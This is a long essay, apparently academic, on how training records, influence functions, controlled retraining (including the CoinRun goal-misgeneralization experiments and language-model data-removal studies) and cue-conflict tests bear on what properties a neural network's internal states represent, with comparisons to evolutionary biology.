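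Donaghy and colleagues trained a language model, Open-1B, with software that fixes the order of every sum and the source of every random number. They published a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a digital fingerprint of the weights for every step. Anyone can repeat a step on an ordinary computer and check that the result matches to the last bit. Exact reproducibility made training about five times as expensive.

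A complete record also requires a lot of storage. A single checkpoint of a model with 70 billion weights takes up about 840 gigabytes, including the optimizer's state, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a 55-day run in which storage grew by about 510 terabytes, mainly because the program saved a checkpoint roughly every two hours. Saving the weights at every step would take far more space. With exact replay, a researcher doesn't need to do this, because they can recompute any step from the nearest earlier checkpoint.

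### Dividing the credit for a step

*LCA* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2019) introduced loss change allocation, a way to divide each change in the error, or "loss", among the weights. A weight's share is the slope of the error with respect to that weight multiplied by the change in the weight, or ∂E/∂w × Δw. A negative share means the weight's movement helped lower the error. If the steps are small, the shares add up to the total change. For larger steps, Lan and colleagues also measure the slope at points within each step.

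One can also divide the change among examples. Suppose a network is trained on two clips and its error is the average of their errors. At some step, the first clip's error has a slope of −3 with respect to one weight, and the second clip's has a slope of +1. The average slope is −1, so with a step size of 0.02 the weight rises by 0.02. The first clip's error changes by −3 × 0.02 = −0.06 and the second clip's by +1 × 0.02 = +0.02, so the average error falls by 0.02.

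No biologist could say this about a particular fly and a particular change in a frog's detector. But the record shows which example favoured the change, not which property of the example did. Suppose the first clip shows a fly, which is small, dark, moving and winged. The slope of −3 comes from the whole clip, so every number in the calculation would be the same whether we said the weight rose because the clip contained wings or because it contained a small dark moving thing.

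(In the two-weight network, each weight belongs to one property, so one can give wings and specks separate shares, but these only reflect how strong the two signals are. In most networks a weight handles a mixture of many properties.)

The shares are also very noisy. Lan and colleagues found that only 50% to 58% of the weights that had any effect helped lower the error at a typical step, depending on the network and the training method. The rest raised it, for example because the current examples were unrepresentative or the step was too large. In one image classifier, the first and last layers raised the error over the whole run, while the layers between them lowered it by more. So we cannot assume that every change to a fly detector's weights made it better at detecting flies. If the detector has a function, it comes from the overall effect of many changes, about half of which raised the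 error.

Two methods from 2025 extend this approach. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) divide the change in each example's error among directions of movement, each combining many weights. They then group examples whose errors change at similar times along the same direction. In a small model learning to add three-digit numbers, grouping examples by their total error separated only the positions of the digits in the answer. The new method also found the examples in which the model had to carry a digit.

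The method returns a set of examples from the record, not a property, and "carrying" is the researchers' description of what the examples have in common. If every sum that required carrying had also contained a 9, and no other sum had, "contains a 9" would have described the set equally well.

*ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2025) divides a network's prediction among weights, examples and training steps at once. The prediction equals what the network would have predicted before training, plus a contribution from each example at each step through each weight, plus the effect of any rule that shrinks the weights. In three small networks, the sum reproduced every classification. With 1,000 steps, a million weights, 10,000 examples and 10 outputs, the full list of contributions would contain a hundred trillion numbers, so in practice researchers add up whichever parts they do not need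 to see separately.

Methods that need less computation divide the credit only among examples. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) gives each example a share of the total fall in the error, and *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) adapts this to Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent. *Traceprop* (2026) proposes keeping compressed copies of the slopes that training already computes for each example and then discards. For text, researchers can also divide an example's credit among its words. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that irrelevant words often obscure the ones that carry a fact. Narrowing the credit to a word or a patch of pixels helps when the two properties are in different places, but not when the same patch is both dark and moving.

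### Leaving one example out

Influence functions estimate how a network's output would have changed if one example had been missing from the training data. Statisticians developed them decades ago, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought them to modern machine learning. Retraining the network once for every example would take far too much computation, so the method bases its estimate on the finished network.

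The output of interest is usually the error on some test case, q. If we leave out an example z from a set of n, the estimated change in that error is

(1/n) · g_qᵀ H⁻¹ g_z.

Here g_z lists the slopes of the error on z with respect to each weight, so it describes the direction and strength of z's effect on the weights. H is the Hessian, a table of how quickly the slopes of the average training error change as the weights move. It measures how strongly the training data as a whole constrain the weights, and its inverse, H⁻¹, converts g_z into the weight changes that would result from leaving z out. The slopes of the test case's error are in g_q. Multiplying them by those weight changes, weight by weight, and adding the products gives the change in the test case's error. A positive result means that leaving out z would make that error worse.

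For example, take a network with one weight and 100 training clips. If z's slope is −3 and H is 2, training without z would leave the weight lower by (1/100) × (1/2) × 3 = 0.015. If the test case's slope is −1, this change would raise its error by 0.015.

Koh and Liang's derivation assumes that the weights minimise the training error, and that this error curves upwards in every direction, so there is only one minimum. Real networks generally break both assumptions. Engineers often stop training before the error reaches a minimum, and many different weight settings can fit the data equally well.

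The second assumption fails in the two-weight network. The error is flat in the direction in which the two inputs conflict, so H has no inverse and the formula is undefined. The usual repair, damping, makes the formula usable by adding a little curvature in every direction. But no clip pulls on the weights in the flat direction, so the formula still attributes none of the difference between the wing and speck networks to any clip.

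Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, investigated why the estimates often disagree with actual retraining. They traced most of the disagreement to three sources: the formula starts from the trained network instead of a fresh one, damping keeps the weights close to where they were, and training had not finished. Bae and colleagues conclude that the estimates fairly accurately predict the effect of adjusting the finished network to do without the example while changing its other predictions as little as possible. This adjustment would mostly preserve the network's choice between two coextensive properties, whereas retraining from a new random start might reverse it.

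Chance also complicates the original question. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) defines an example's influence as its effect on the range of networks that training could produce. *f-INE* (2025) shows that influence scores from three common methods change when only the order of the data changes. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) explains that if a learner's actions affect what it encounters next, as a frog's do, removing one example also changes the later data.

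### Do influential examples have the right property?

Earlier studies of influence in language models had mostly judged the top-scoring examples without checking that the model had learned the relevant property from them. In November 2026, *Under the Influence*, by Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, reported a controlled test. They chose a target property, such as a grammatical construction, and trained one model on all the training text and another only on the sentences without that property.

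They then gave both models pairs of sentences such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". If the full model preferred the correct sentence and the filtered model did not, the full model had probably learned the preference from the removed sentences. A good influence method should therefore give those sentences high scores.

The models were versions of GPT-2, an older language model, trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The researchers compared three methods that differ in how they handle H. GradSim ignores it and compares only the examples' slopes. TrackStar estimates it from how the slopes vary together, and K-FAC approximates it for each layer using smaller tables.

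They tested four grammatical constructions, and filtering had a clear effect on most of them in the larger models. For words such as "anymore", which normally need a negative sentence, filtering cut the largest model's accuracy from 86% to 54%, where guessing would give 50%. With a few exceptions, all three methods gave sentences with the target property a higher average score than the rest.

The top ten sentences for each question were more mixed. In the largest model, up to 86% of them had the target property for sentences such as "There are few cars", but at most about 51% did for words such as "anymore" and for word order in questions, and at most 30% did for words such as "himself". A simple keyword search found "himself" sentences every time. Many of the top sentences without the target property were still relevant. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn that "himself"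 goes with "boy".

Facts were harder to trace to particular sentences. To remove the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, for example, the researchers took out every sentence that mentioned both Warsaw and Poland, and some that mentioned only one. Across all the facts tested, this filtering reduced accuracy by only 3.7 percentage points for a model trained on general text and 3.2 points for one trained on Wikipedia. The influence test used only the facts that the full model knew and the filtered model did not, which left 52 facts for the first model and 261 for the second. Of the ten sentences ranked most influential for each fact, at most 35% mentioned both parts of the fact in general text, and at most 26% did in Wikipedia. Of the top K-FAC sentences the researchers examined from Wikipedia, 66% mentioned only one part.

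K-FAC did best on grammar and TrackStar on facts, while GradSim was the weakest. The study used small models and a single random seed, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger models.

Sindlinger and colleagues stress that a high score can be misleading even when the method works well. A training example may score highly for a question about some property because it shares with the question a different feature that occurs alongside that property. To reduce this problem, they subtracted each example's score for the incorrect sentence from its score for the correct one. This made a large difference for "himself" and "anymore". But the subtraction requires two sentences that differ in little besides the target property, so someone has to separate the properties before the method can.

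*Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case of such confusion. Researchers often treat two examples as related if they push a model's weights in similar directions, and some take this to mean that the examples require the same skill. But in ordinary tests, questions that require the same skill also tend to have the same answer format, such as multiple choice. Kim and colleagues rewrote the questions from five tests in seven formats. Different tests in the same format had a similarity of about 0.4, where 1 means identical directions, while the same test in two very different formats had a similarity of about 0. The method had mostly been detecting format, and nobody could have established this from the original questions because format and skill went together in them.

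### What a perfect record leaves open

A record can show whether two properties were coextensive. If one clip in a million contains a wingless pellet, a researcher can find it, look up when the training program used it, and calculate how it changed the weights. But the researcher needs a reliable way to recognise the property. Sindlinger and colleagues used a program that analyses grammar, and they suspect it missed some of the "there are" sentences.

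Biologists have to infer most of this. A fossil may preserve a frog's bones and occasionally its last meal, but it can't show which meals led to more offspring. The genomes of living frogs contain traces of past selection, such as a stretch of unusually uniform DNA around a gene that spread quickly, but the same stretch includes any useless genes that spread with it. Even when laboratories freeze samples of bacteria during evolution experiments, the samples preserve the organisms but not the events that made some of them succeed.

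When the record contains no counterexample, however, more detail does not solve the disjunction problem. Suppose we had a complete record of every clip, slope and weight in a run where wings and small, dark, moving things always occurred together. We could replace each statement that a clip contained wings with the statement that it contained a small, dark, moving thing, and the description of the run would still be true. The problem here therefore does not come from missing evidence about the past, as one might suspect it does with the frog.

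One can also use the saved weights to calculate how each network would respond to a pellet, and Eichin and colleagues' method can then divide that response into the parts contributed by the starting weights and by training. For a wingless pellet, the starting weights contribute 0 in the wing network and 3 in the speck network, while training contributes −0.8 in both. These results are evidence about content on a view like Neander's, which takes account of what a system responds to, but not on a theory that appeals only to selection.

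## Retraining with the properties separated

The two-weight network's training record contains no wingless pellets, but a researcher can add some and train the network again. In this method, called controlled retraining, the researcher changes only the examples that link two properties and keeps the network's design, the training program and most of the examples the same. Influence functions use the finished network to estimate what a missing example would have changed, whereas retraining measures it. Because results also vary with the random seed, researchers usually train several copies on each version of the data and compare the averages.

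### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a network to play it by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards instead of labelled answers. The only reward was 10 for touching the coin, which also ended the level. The 100,000 training levels had different layouts, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. "Get the coin" and "run to the right-hand end" therefore fitted the rewards equally well.

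The trained agent reached the coin reliably. The researchers then put coins in random places that the agent could reach, and it generally ran past them to the end of the level, still dodging monsters and jumping over obstacles. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent kept its abilities in the new levels but used them for something other than what had earned the reward.

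They then trained a series of agents, varying only the share of levels in which the coin was placed at random. When just 2% of the levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents missed it far less often, and larger shares reduced the misses further. The original levels had varied widely in layout, but the coin was always at the end.

An agent that ignores coins will still bump into some of them, so Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would collect a coin that was invisible to it. Even the agent trained with every coin at the end missed fewer coins than this baseline predicts, so it may not have ignored them completely.

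Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* with a different baseline. Their agent, which had also trained with every coin at the end, collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels with moved coins. A program that chose randomly between moving right and jumping right collected it in 55.50%. They think the agent may have done slightly better because it avoided monsters and lava. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was visible behind it.

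A little variety does not always work so well. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in a maze, always placing the cheese in the top right corner, and this agent went to the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. They retrained it with the cheese placed randomly in a region around the corner, which they enlarged in steps. The agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. Perhaps placing the cheese two squares from the corner does little to discourage going there, whereas an agent that runs to the end of a level can earn nothing if the coin is in the middle.

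The original CoinRun agent had two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that predicted how much reward would follow. The critic predicted much more reward at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the actor went through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The critic's prediction was highest just before the wall. The reward came from the coin, but the actor followed a direction and the critic responded most to the wall, so there is no single answer to what "the agent" had learned to track.

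### One bit from a person

Armstrong and colleagues also tried to correct the agent without giving it any rewards in the new levels. Their method, a proprietary algorithm called ACE, compared the training levels with recordings from 50 levels in which the coin had moved. It produced two candidate rules for what earned the reward, which corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. A person then looked at a picture illustrating each rule and chose the coin rule.

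After further training on the chosen rule, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of the test levels. Another version, which received no help from a person and pursued the average of the two rules, collected it in 65.42%. Both did better than the standard agent.

The recordings showed that the coin and the end of the level could be in different places, but they contained no rewards, so they could not show which of the two had mattered. A person had to choose between them, and the version without a person pursued both.

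### Taking evidence out of the text

CoinRun's designers could put the coin anywhere, but ordinary text is harder to rearrange, so researchers who study language models often remove one kind of sentence from the training data and retrain.

*Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (Misra and Mahowald, 2024) studies phrases like "a beautiful five days", which are odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. A model might learn that such phrases are acceptable from examples of them, or by generalising from more common phrases. The researchers trained small models on 100 million words or parts of words, a human-like amount. This text contained 2,448 detected examples of the construction, in about 0.02% of its utterances.

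The test used 2,027 phrases absent from the training text. A model passed an item only if it ranked the correct phrase above all four altered versions, such as "a five beautiful days", so guessing would succeed 6.25% of the time. Models trained on the full text passed about 70% of items. When the researchers removed every detected example and added other text to keep the total the same, new models still passed 47%.

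In another version of the text, the researchers replaced the examples with scrambled ones such as "five beautiful a days". Models trained on this text scored only 37% on the scrambled pattern, although it appeared there many times. Other parts of the language evidently helped models learn the real construction.

To find that support, the researchers also removed related phrases. Removing plural amounts that behave as a single unit, as in "a few days" or "six months is a long time", made the unseen phrases 36.5% less likely on average. It also mattered that adjectives follow "a" or "an" about 14.6 times as often as numbers do. Removing phrases like "the beautiful five days", which look most like the construction, had almost no effect. Removing a large random sample of text had less effect than removing the phrases that mattered.

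The detector might have missed some examples, which could explain the 47%. Misra and Mahowald tested this by leaving 300 scrambled phrases in the text, more than they thought the detector could have missed, and found that these had almost no effect on the scores.

Two kinds of evidence can occur together in nearly every case. English speakers accept "The meeting lasted one hour" but not "One hour was lasted by the meeting". A learner might reject the passive because "last" is common in the active and almost never passive, an explanation linguists call entrenchment. The learner might instead reject it because the meeting does nothing to the hour. Verbs that describe no effect on anything are also rarely passive, so ordinary text gives little evidence for choosing between the two explanations.

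Leong and Linzen (2026), in *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*, separated the properties by changing the training text. They measured each verb's "passive drop", which is how much lower a model scores the passive sentence than the active one. For models trained on 100 million words of unaltered text, the drop correlated closely with human judgements (r = 0.91 across verbs).

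To test the effect of frequency, the researchers removed training sentences so that ordinary verbs appeared in the passive as rarely as the exceptional ones. "Drop", for example, occurred in 3,279 active and 1,146 passive sentences. They kept 3,253 of the active sentences and 18 of the passive ones, to match the ratio for "last". They did this for twelve pairs of verbs, with five seeds each, and the passive drop rose by 2 to 4 points in every pair. In most pairs it did not reach the level of the exceptional verb, so frequency was only part of the explanation.

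To test the effect of meaning, the researchers put exceptional verbs into active sentences that had contained ordinary ones, such as one in which a pilot "lasted" a bomb into the water. They removed an equal number of each verb's original active sentences to keep its frequency the same. Replacing 30% of the original sentences reduced the passive drop by an average of 1.25 points, and replacing 70% reduced it by 2.53. The effect was consistent for "cost" and "resemble" but not for "last". The replacement had left most uses of "last" unchanged.

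A third experiment used an invented verb, which appeared in up to 2,000 active sentences and no passive ones. The more often it appeared, the larger its passive drop became, as entrenchment predicts. The drop was also slightly larger when the verb described actions with strong effects, such as robbing or frightening (p = 0.049). Leong and Linzen count this as support for the role of meaning, but they had predicted the opposite, that such verbs would be easier to make passive. These results support a role for frequency much more strongly than a role for meaning.

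Entrenchment has a close rival called preemption. Children have to learn not to say "Mom laughed the baby", although adults rarely correct them. According to preemption, they learn this by hearing "Mom made the baby laugh" in situations where "laughed the baby" would have meant the same thing. Those sentences also count as evidence under entrenchment, because it counts every use of "laugh", so the two explanations are very hard to separate by observing children.

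In September 2026, Wang, Shi and Misra separated the properties by retraining language models in *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*. Their text was 26 million words of conversation between children and their caregivers. "Laugh" occurred in it 1,781 times, 99 of them in the "made the baby laugh" pattern. One version of the text left out those 99 uses, and another left out 99 other uses of "laugh", so the verb was equally frequent in both and only the kind of evidence differed. The researchers trained on both versions with five seeds for each of six verbs, for a total of 60 training runs.

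For most of the verbs, removing "made the baby laugh" made "laughed the baby" less likely, the opposite of what preemption predicts. The models seem to have treated the two patterns as similar, so that exposure to one made the other more acceptable. They may have learned this link from verbs like "boil", which allow both "she boiled the water" and "she made the water boil".

When the researchers removed the "made" pattern for all verbs (7,452 sentences), the results shifted slightly in the direction preemption predicts. A study that changed only one verb at a time would have missed this shift, so the result of a retraining experiment can depend on how widely the researcher breaks the link.

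### Bacteria and flies

Biologists can also rerun evolution, on a smaller scale. In 1988 Richard Lenski began growing twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* in flasks with a little glucose, and he and his colleagues have frozen samples every 500 generations. The frozen bacteria can be revived, so the samples work much like a network's checkpoints. The flasks also contain citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, one population had begun to feed on it.

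The ability to use citrate might have needed only one extremely rare mutation, or it might have needed earlier mutations first. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical Contingency and the Evolution of a Key Innovation*, restarted the population from different points in its past. They found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor or among 9 trillion cells descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Bacteria from later samples evolved the ability significantly more often. The researchers concluded that some preparatory mutation had arisen by generation 20,000.

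These replays kept the environment the same and changed the starting point, so they are closer to restarting a network from different checkpoints than to adding wingless pellets. A network's seed can fix every random choice in a run, but the biologists could not repeat the mutations and had to make up for this by using very large numbers of cells.

In *Experimental Evolution of Prepared Learning*, Dunlap and Stephens (2014) changed the environment instead. They let fruit flies choose between egg-laying sites that differed in both colour and smell, after pairing one kind of site with bitter quinine. In some populations, colour was the more reliable guide to which site to avoid, and in others smell was. After 40 generations, flies from the smell populations learned better about smells than about colours, and flies from the colour populations did the reverse. The review *Origins of Knowledge*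 cites this as support for the idea that the reliability of associations in a species' past shapes what its members learn easily.

The flies evolved a readiness to learn about one cue, so the experiment is most directly about where a learner's biases come from. If we found a wild fly that learned more readily about smells, these results would make it more plausible that smells had been reliable cues for its ancestors. They could not show that this was so, because many other differences might have had the same effect.

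Nobody can restart the flies' evolution the way Lenski's group can restart that of its bacteria. The fly laboratory lost its evolved populations when it had to close during the pandemic, according to its web page, *Experimental evolution of cognition*.

### Does a new run reveal what the old one selected for?

If an agent trained with moved coins heads for the coin, that does not show that the original training also selected for getting the coin, or that the original agent makes a mistake when it runs past one.

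One argument for this conclusion is that "selection for" is a causal claim, and causal claims have implications for cases that never occurred. Sober's claim that the toy selects for smallness implies that a small red ball would have reached the bottom. If we put a small red ball in the toy and it reaches the bottom, it would be odd to object that the toy now has a different history. The holes have not changed, so the ball's fall shows which property they were sorting by before.

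Retraining in CoinRun likewise leaves the reward rule unchanged. Even during the original training, the rule would have given a reward of 10 for a coin in the middle of a level and nothing for touching the end wall, just as pellets contained no food before any frog snapped at one.

However, each example changes the network, whereas the toy's holes stay the same size whatever passes through them. The retrained agent heads for coins because running to the end earned no reward in some of its levels. The original agent was never updated on such a level. If a state's function depends on what actually helped to produce and keep it, then the retrained agent's coin detector owes its function to the new levels, and the original agent may not have a coin detector. Artiga's complaint about the frog applies here too. It seems strange for the meaning of an actual frog's state to depend on what frogs would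 have evolved to track in a different world.

The two-weight network strengthens this objection, because the label on an added wingless pellet determines whether the retrained network relies on wings or on specks. The original clips included no such label, so neither version of the experiment can show what the original run selected for.

How strong the objection is depends on whether the original process already determined how it would treat the new cases. The reward rule determined this in CoinRun, and the lack of food in pellets determined it in evolution. In such cases, the new run reveals a difference that already existed. A set of labelled clips does not determine how a pellet should be labelled, so the researcher who labels it creates the difference.

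Even in CoinRun, though, anyone could have learned from the game's code that only the coin gives a reward. The retraining shows that this kind of network can learn to find the coin, so the original agent's failure was not due to a limit on what its network could detect. That matters on theories like Neander's, which limit content to what a system is able to respond to.

It also does not follow that the original agent's states represent the coin. In every training level, the agent reached the coin by moving right, so moving right also helped to earn the reward. Langosco and colleagues describe a clearer case of such a chain, a game in which an agent collected keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. It had trained with twice as many chests as keys. When they gave it twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys, although it could use only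 half of them. Training with plenty of keys might well have corrected this, but collecting keys had contributed to the original agent's success. As with specks, flies and food, showing that one link in the chain earns the reward does not make the other links irrelevant.

### When another cause can take over

The language studies mostly test which of several things in the training text contributed to the result. The researcher doesn't have to invent any answers, so this seems a safer use of retraining. But it can still mislead if another cause replaces the one the researcher removes.

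In the version of the two-weight network where the wing signal is three times as strong, both weights start at zero. If we retrain it without the wing signal, b is always 0 and training ends at u = 1. If we retrain it without the speck signal, a is always 0 and training ends at v = ⅓. Both retrained networks answer every clip correctly, although in the original network wings supplied 0.9 of the output for a fly and specks supplied 0.1. Accuracy after retraining therefore doesn't show how much the original network relied on each signal. Geneticists have the same difficulty when they disable a gene and a similar gene takes over its function.

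So the 47% that Misra and Mahowald found without any examples of the construction does not measure how much related phrases contributed when the examples were present. Their other results suggest that this contribution was smaller. When they removed only the related phrases, the scores fell much less, though in some cases still significantly.

A researcher can reduce this uncertainty by going back to the original run, as Wang and colleagues did with models trained on the full text. They found every batch of training examples that contained a phrase like "made the baby laugh", and compared each model just before and just after that batch. Preemption predicts that "made the baby laugh" should become more likely and "laughed the baby" less likely. Instead, the two usually rose or fell together. This agrees with the retrained models' results on single verbs, and it comes from the original training,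 whose effects the researchers wanted to explain.

Checking the original run preserves the actual training history but cannot isolate the effect of one phrase, because a batch contains many other sentences. Retraining isolates the phrase but changes the history. When both methods give the same answer, it is hard to argue that the retrained models show only what would have happened in some other history.

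### Content as the direction of correction

The argument so far assumes that content depends on a state's past. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, makes it depend on the future instead. On this theory, a state represents whatever property it would most probably come to indicate better in the system's environment if error correction revised it.

Buckner describes how his three-year-old daughter saw a tiger at the zoo and called it a big kitty. At that time, both cats and tigers triggered the mental state behind the word, and she had never been able to tell them apart any better. But further experience would very probably lead her to stop applying it to tigers. The state therefore already meant *cat*, and she was wrong about the tiger. This allows for error without assuming that the state once worked perfectly.

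The correction has to come from the system's own failed predictions. Someone who mistakes a plastic decoy for a duck will expect quacking and feathers. When these do not appear, the person can give more weight to quacking and less to the outline on the water, without being told that the object is not a duck.

Buckner argues that the theory can guide experiments on animals. Ravens hide food more carefully when another raven is watching, but researchers long disagreed about whether ravens represent *seeing* or only the direction of the other bird's gaze. In 2016 Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner taught ravens to use a peephole to find food that someone else was hiding. Later, when the ravens hid their own food near an open peephole and heard another raven behind it, they behaved as if that raven were watching, even though they could not see its gaze. Buckner concludes that the ravens' state had meant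 *seeing* all along, because they could extend it to an unfamiliar cue, the peephole.

If a frog cannot learn to stop snapping at pellets, no correction is making its internal state track flies or food. Buckner allows that natural selection may give the state a simpler kind of content, but not the more ambitious kind that the theory describes.

A network with frozen weights seems to be in the frog's position. Engineers usually stop changing a network's weights before they put it to use, so its mistakes after that don't change them. Buckner adds in a note that a system unable to improve, even given robust evidence of its mistakes, should not get contents beyond what it could discriminate at its best. The clause "if it revised the state at all" may therefore not help here, even though we can still ask what training would do if someone restarted it.

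Suppose an engineer copies a network in the middle of training, freezes one copy and goes on training the other. At the moment of copying, both have the same weights and would respond identically to every input. On this theory, only the copy still in training could have the ambitious kind of content. A defender could reply that the copies differ in what their mistakes will lead to, which is what content depends on in this theory. The theory would still have the strange consequence that an engineer can change what a network represents by stopping its training, without changing any weights.

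A defender could also argue that the frozen network can still improve, since anyone with the training program could resume training. It is unclear whether that ability belongs to the network or to the engineer. Language models can also often correct themselves within a conversation while their weights stay the same. If that counts as revision, a frozen model might keep some forward-looking content, but such corrections normally disappear when the conversation ends.

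The theory also fits some kinds of training better than others. Buckner sets aside learning from labels, because whoever supplies the labels then determines which answers are right, which is what the theory is meant to explain. For example, if we continue training both the speck and wing networks on clips that include wingless pellets labelled "no", both end at u = 0 and v = ⅓ and rely on wings alone. If the pellets are labelled "yes", both end at u = 1 and v = 0 and rely on specks alone. The label therefore determines the direction of correction, which is the same for both networks despite their different starting points.

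A network that learns by predicting its own input is closer to what Buckner has in mind. Language models, for example, learn to predict the next word, and their errors are corrected against the actual text. The critic in CoinRun also learns from failed predictions, but it predicts reward rather than its input. If it kept learning in levels where the coin had been moved, it would predict a reward at the wall, receive none, and probably shift its predictions towards the coin. One could then say that it already represented the coin, though badly, before this retraining. But in levels where the coin never moves, no failed prediction would favour the coin over the wall.

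Buckner accepts something similar for people, quoting William James, who asked whether we would ever distinguish coldness from wetness if all cold things were wet and all wet things cold. So on the forward-looking theory, two properties that always occurred together in training need not cause a problem if the network later encounters one without the other while it is still learning.

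## Testing outside the training data

Retraining produces a second network, so findings about it may not hold for the first. A researcher can instead keep the weights fixed and test the trained network on an input unlike any in its training data. A single clip of a wingless pellet, in which the candidate properties conflict, is enough to tell the speck and wing networks apart. Researchers can also change a network's internal states while it runs and observe the effect on its answers.

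Biologists alter both the inputs and the inner states of animals. Franklin and colleagues altered the input by offering beetles glossy and matte models, and neuroscientists alter inner states by silencing or damaging parts of the brain. But the rest of the brain reacts to such damage. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on a brain region that zebra finches use in singing. Suddenly silencing the region disrupts the song immediately, but the birds recover after permanent damage. The sudden silencing upsets other circuits that receive signals from the region, so anyone who tried only silencing would overestimate the region's role in singing.

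A network is much easier to experiment on than a frog. A researcher can read and set any of the network's inner states, undo the change, and run it on the same clip repeatedly, whereas a frog learns and tires, and electrodes reach only some of its cells. But networks also react to damage. Hu and colleagues note that when researchers disable some of a language model's attention heads, which carry information between words, later parts of the model partly compensate, by amounts that vary with the input.

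### The cat with elephant skin

In photographs, an animal's shape nearly always goes with the texture of its coat, so a network that recognises cats could be using either. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made pictures in which the two conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They used style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another. They made 1,280 such pictures from 16 object categories, using only source pictures that all four networks they tested had classified correctly.

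The networks were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One of them, ResNet-50, classified an image of a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an Indian elephant. Counting only answers that matched either the shape or the texture, ResNet-50 chose the shape 22.1% of the time, the other networks between 17.2% and 42.9%, and people 95.9%.

Texture was evidently a good guide to what ordinary photographs showed. Networks that could combine information only within patches of 9 by 9 pixels included the right answer in their top five for 70% of ImageNet pictures. Geirhos and colleagues then retrained ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet with each picture redone in the style of a randomly chosen painting. Its share of shape answers rose to 81%.

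### A property missing from the list

The idea that such networks are biased towards texture became influential. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) found three faults in the test behind it. The textures included colours and bits of outline. They also covered the background, so the elephant texture filled more of the picture than the cat shape. And people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

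Burgert and colleagues suppressed one kind of information at a time instead of using images with conflicting information. To disrupt an object's overall shape, they cut the picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the squares. Shuffling a 6-by-6 grid also broke up the shapes of the object's parts, called local shape. A smoothing filter removed much of the texture while preserving most edges. ResNet-50 kept 83% of its normal accuracy without overall shape and 80% without texture, but only 28% without local shape. People kept 76% without local shape, and a ResNet-50 trained by a more modern method kept 62%.

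The original test may therefore have left out the property that mattered most. Some of Geirhos and colleagues' "textures" were pictures of many identical objects side by side, such as bottles. If a network answered "bottle" to an image of a car covered in little bottles, it might have recognised the shape of a bottle, but the test would have counted the answer as a texture choice.

The two sets of results contradict each other less than the papers' titles do, because suppression tests measure how well a network performs without a feature, while conflict tests measure which feature determines its output when two disagree. The wing network still outputs yes for a fly whose wings are out of view, but whenever wings and specks conflict, the wings determine its output. ResNet-50 could likewise keep most of its accuracy without texture and still classify by texture in a conflict.

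Burgert and colleagues acknowledge two problems with suppression. Their filters reduce a property without removing it, and shuffling adds block-like edges that may confuse a network for other reasons. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that the Burgert study also did not fully account for fine texture.

Kim and colleagues found further faults in the conflict-picture test. In one picture that should combine a keyboard's shape with an elephant's texture, the keyboard isn't visible. The scoring also covered only the 16 categories in the test. When Kim and colleagues counted each network's first choice among all its categories, it matched the shape in an average of 4% of pictures and the texture in 21%. About three quarters of the first choices therefore matched neither, and a ratio of shape answers to texture answers excludes them.

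These faults are partly due to careless pictures, but better pictures would not remove the underlying difficulty. A conflict test can only distinguish between properties that its designer thought to separate, and each of those properties comes with others. Even the wingless pellet lacks legs as well as wings, and probably moves differently from a fly. If a real network rejects it, any of these differences might be the reason.

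### Patterns that people do not see

A network may also use a property that nobody would think to list. Researchers found such properties through adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. Training calculates how the error depends on each weight. To make an adversarial example, one can instead keep the weights fixed, calculate how the error depends on each pixel, and change every pixel very slightly in the direction that raises the error. In a well-known case, a network classified a picture of a panda altered this way as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, though it still looked exactly like a panda to people.

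Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial examples often exploit patterns that really do predict the right answer. Many researchers had thought they exploited quirks of the network or accidents of its training data. For two classes, with the answer y equal to +1 or −1, the paper calls a feature f useful if y·f(x) is positive on average over pictures x. A useful feature is robust if that average stays positive even after an adversary makes the worst possible small change to each picture. A useful feature that isn't robust helps predict the answer on ordinary pictures, but a change too small for people to notice can make it predict the wrong one.

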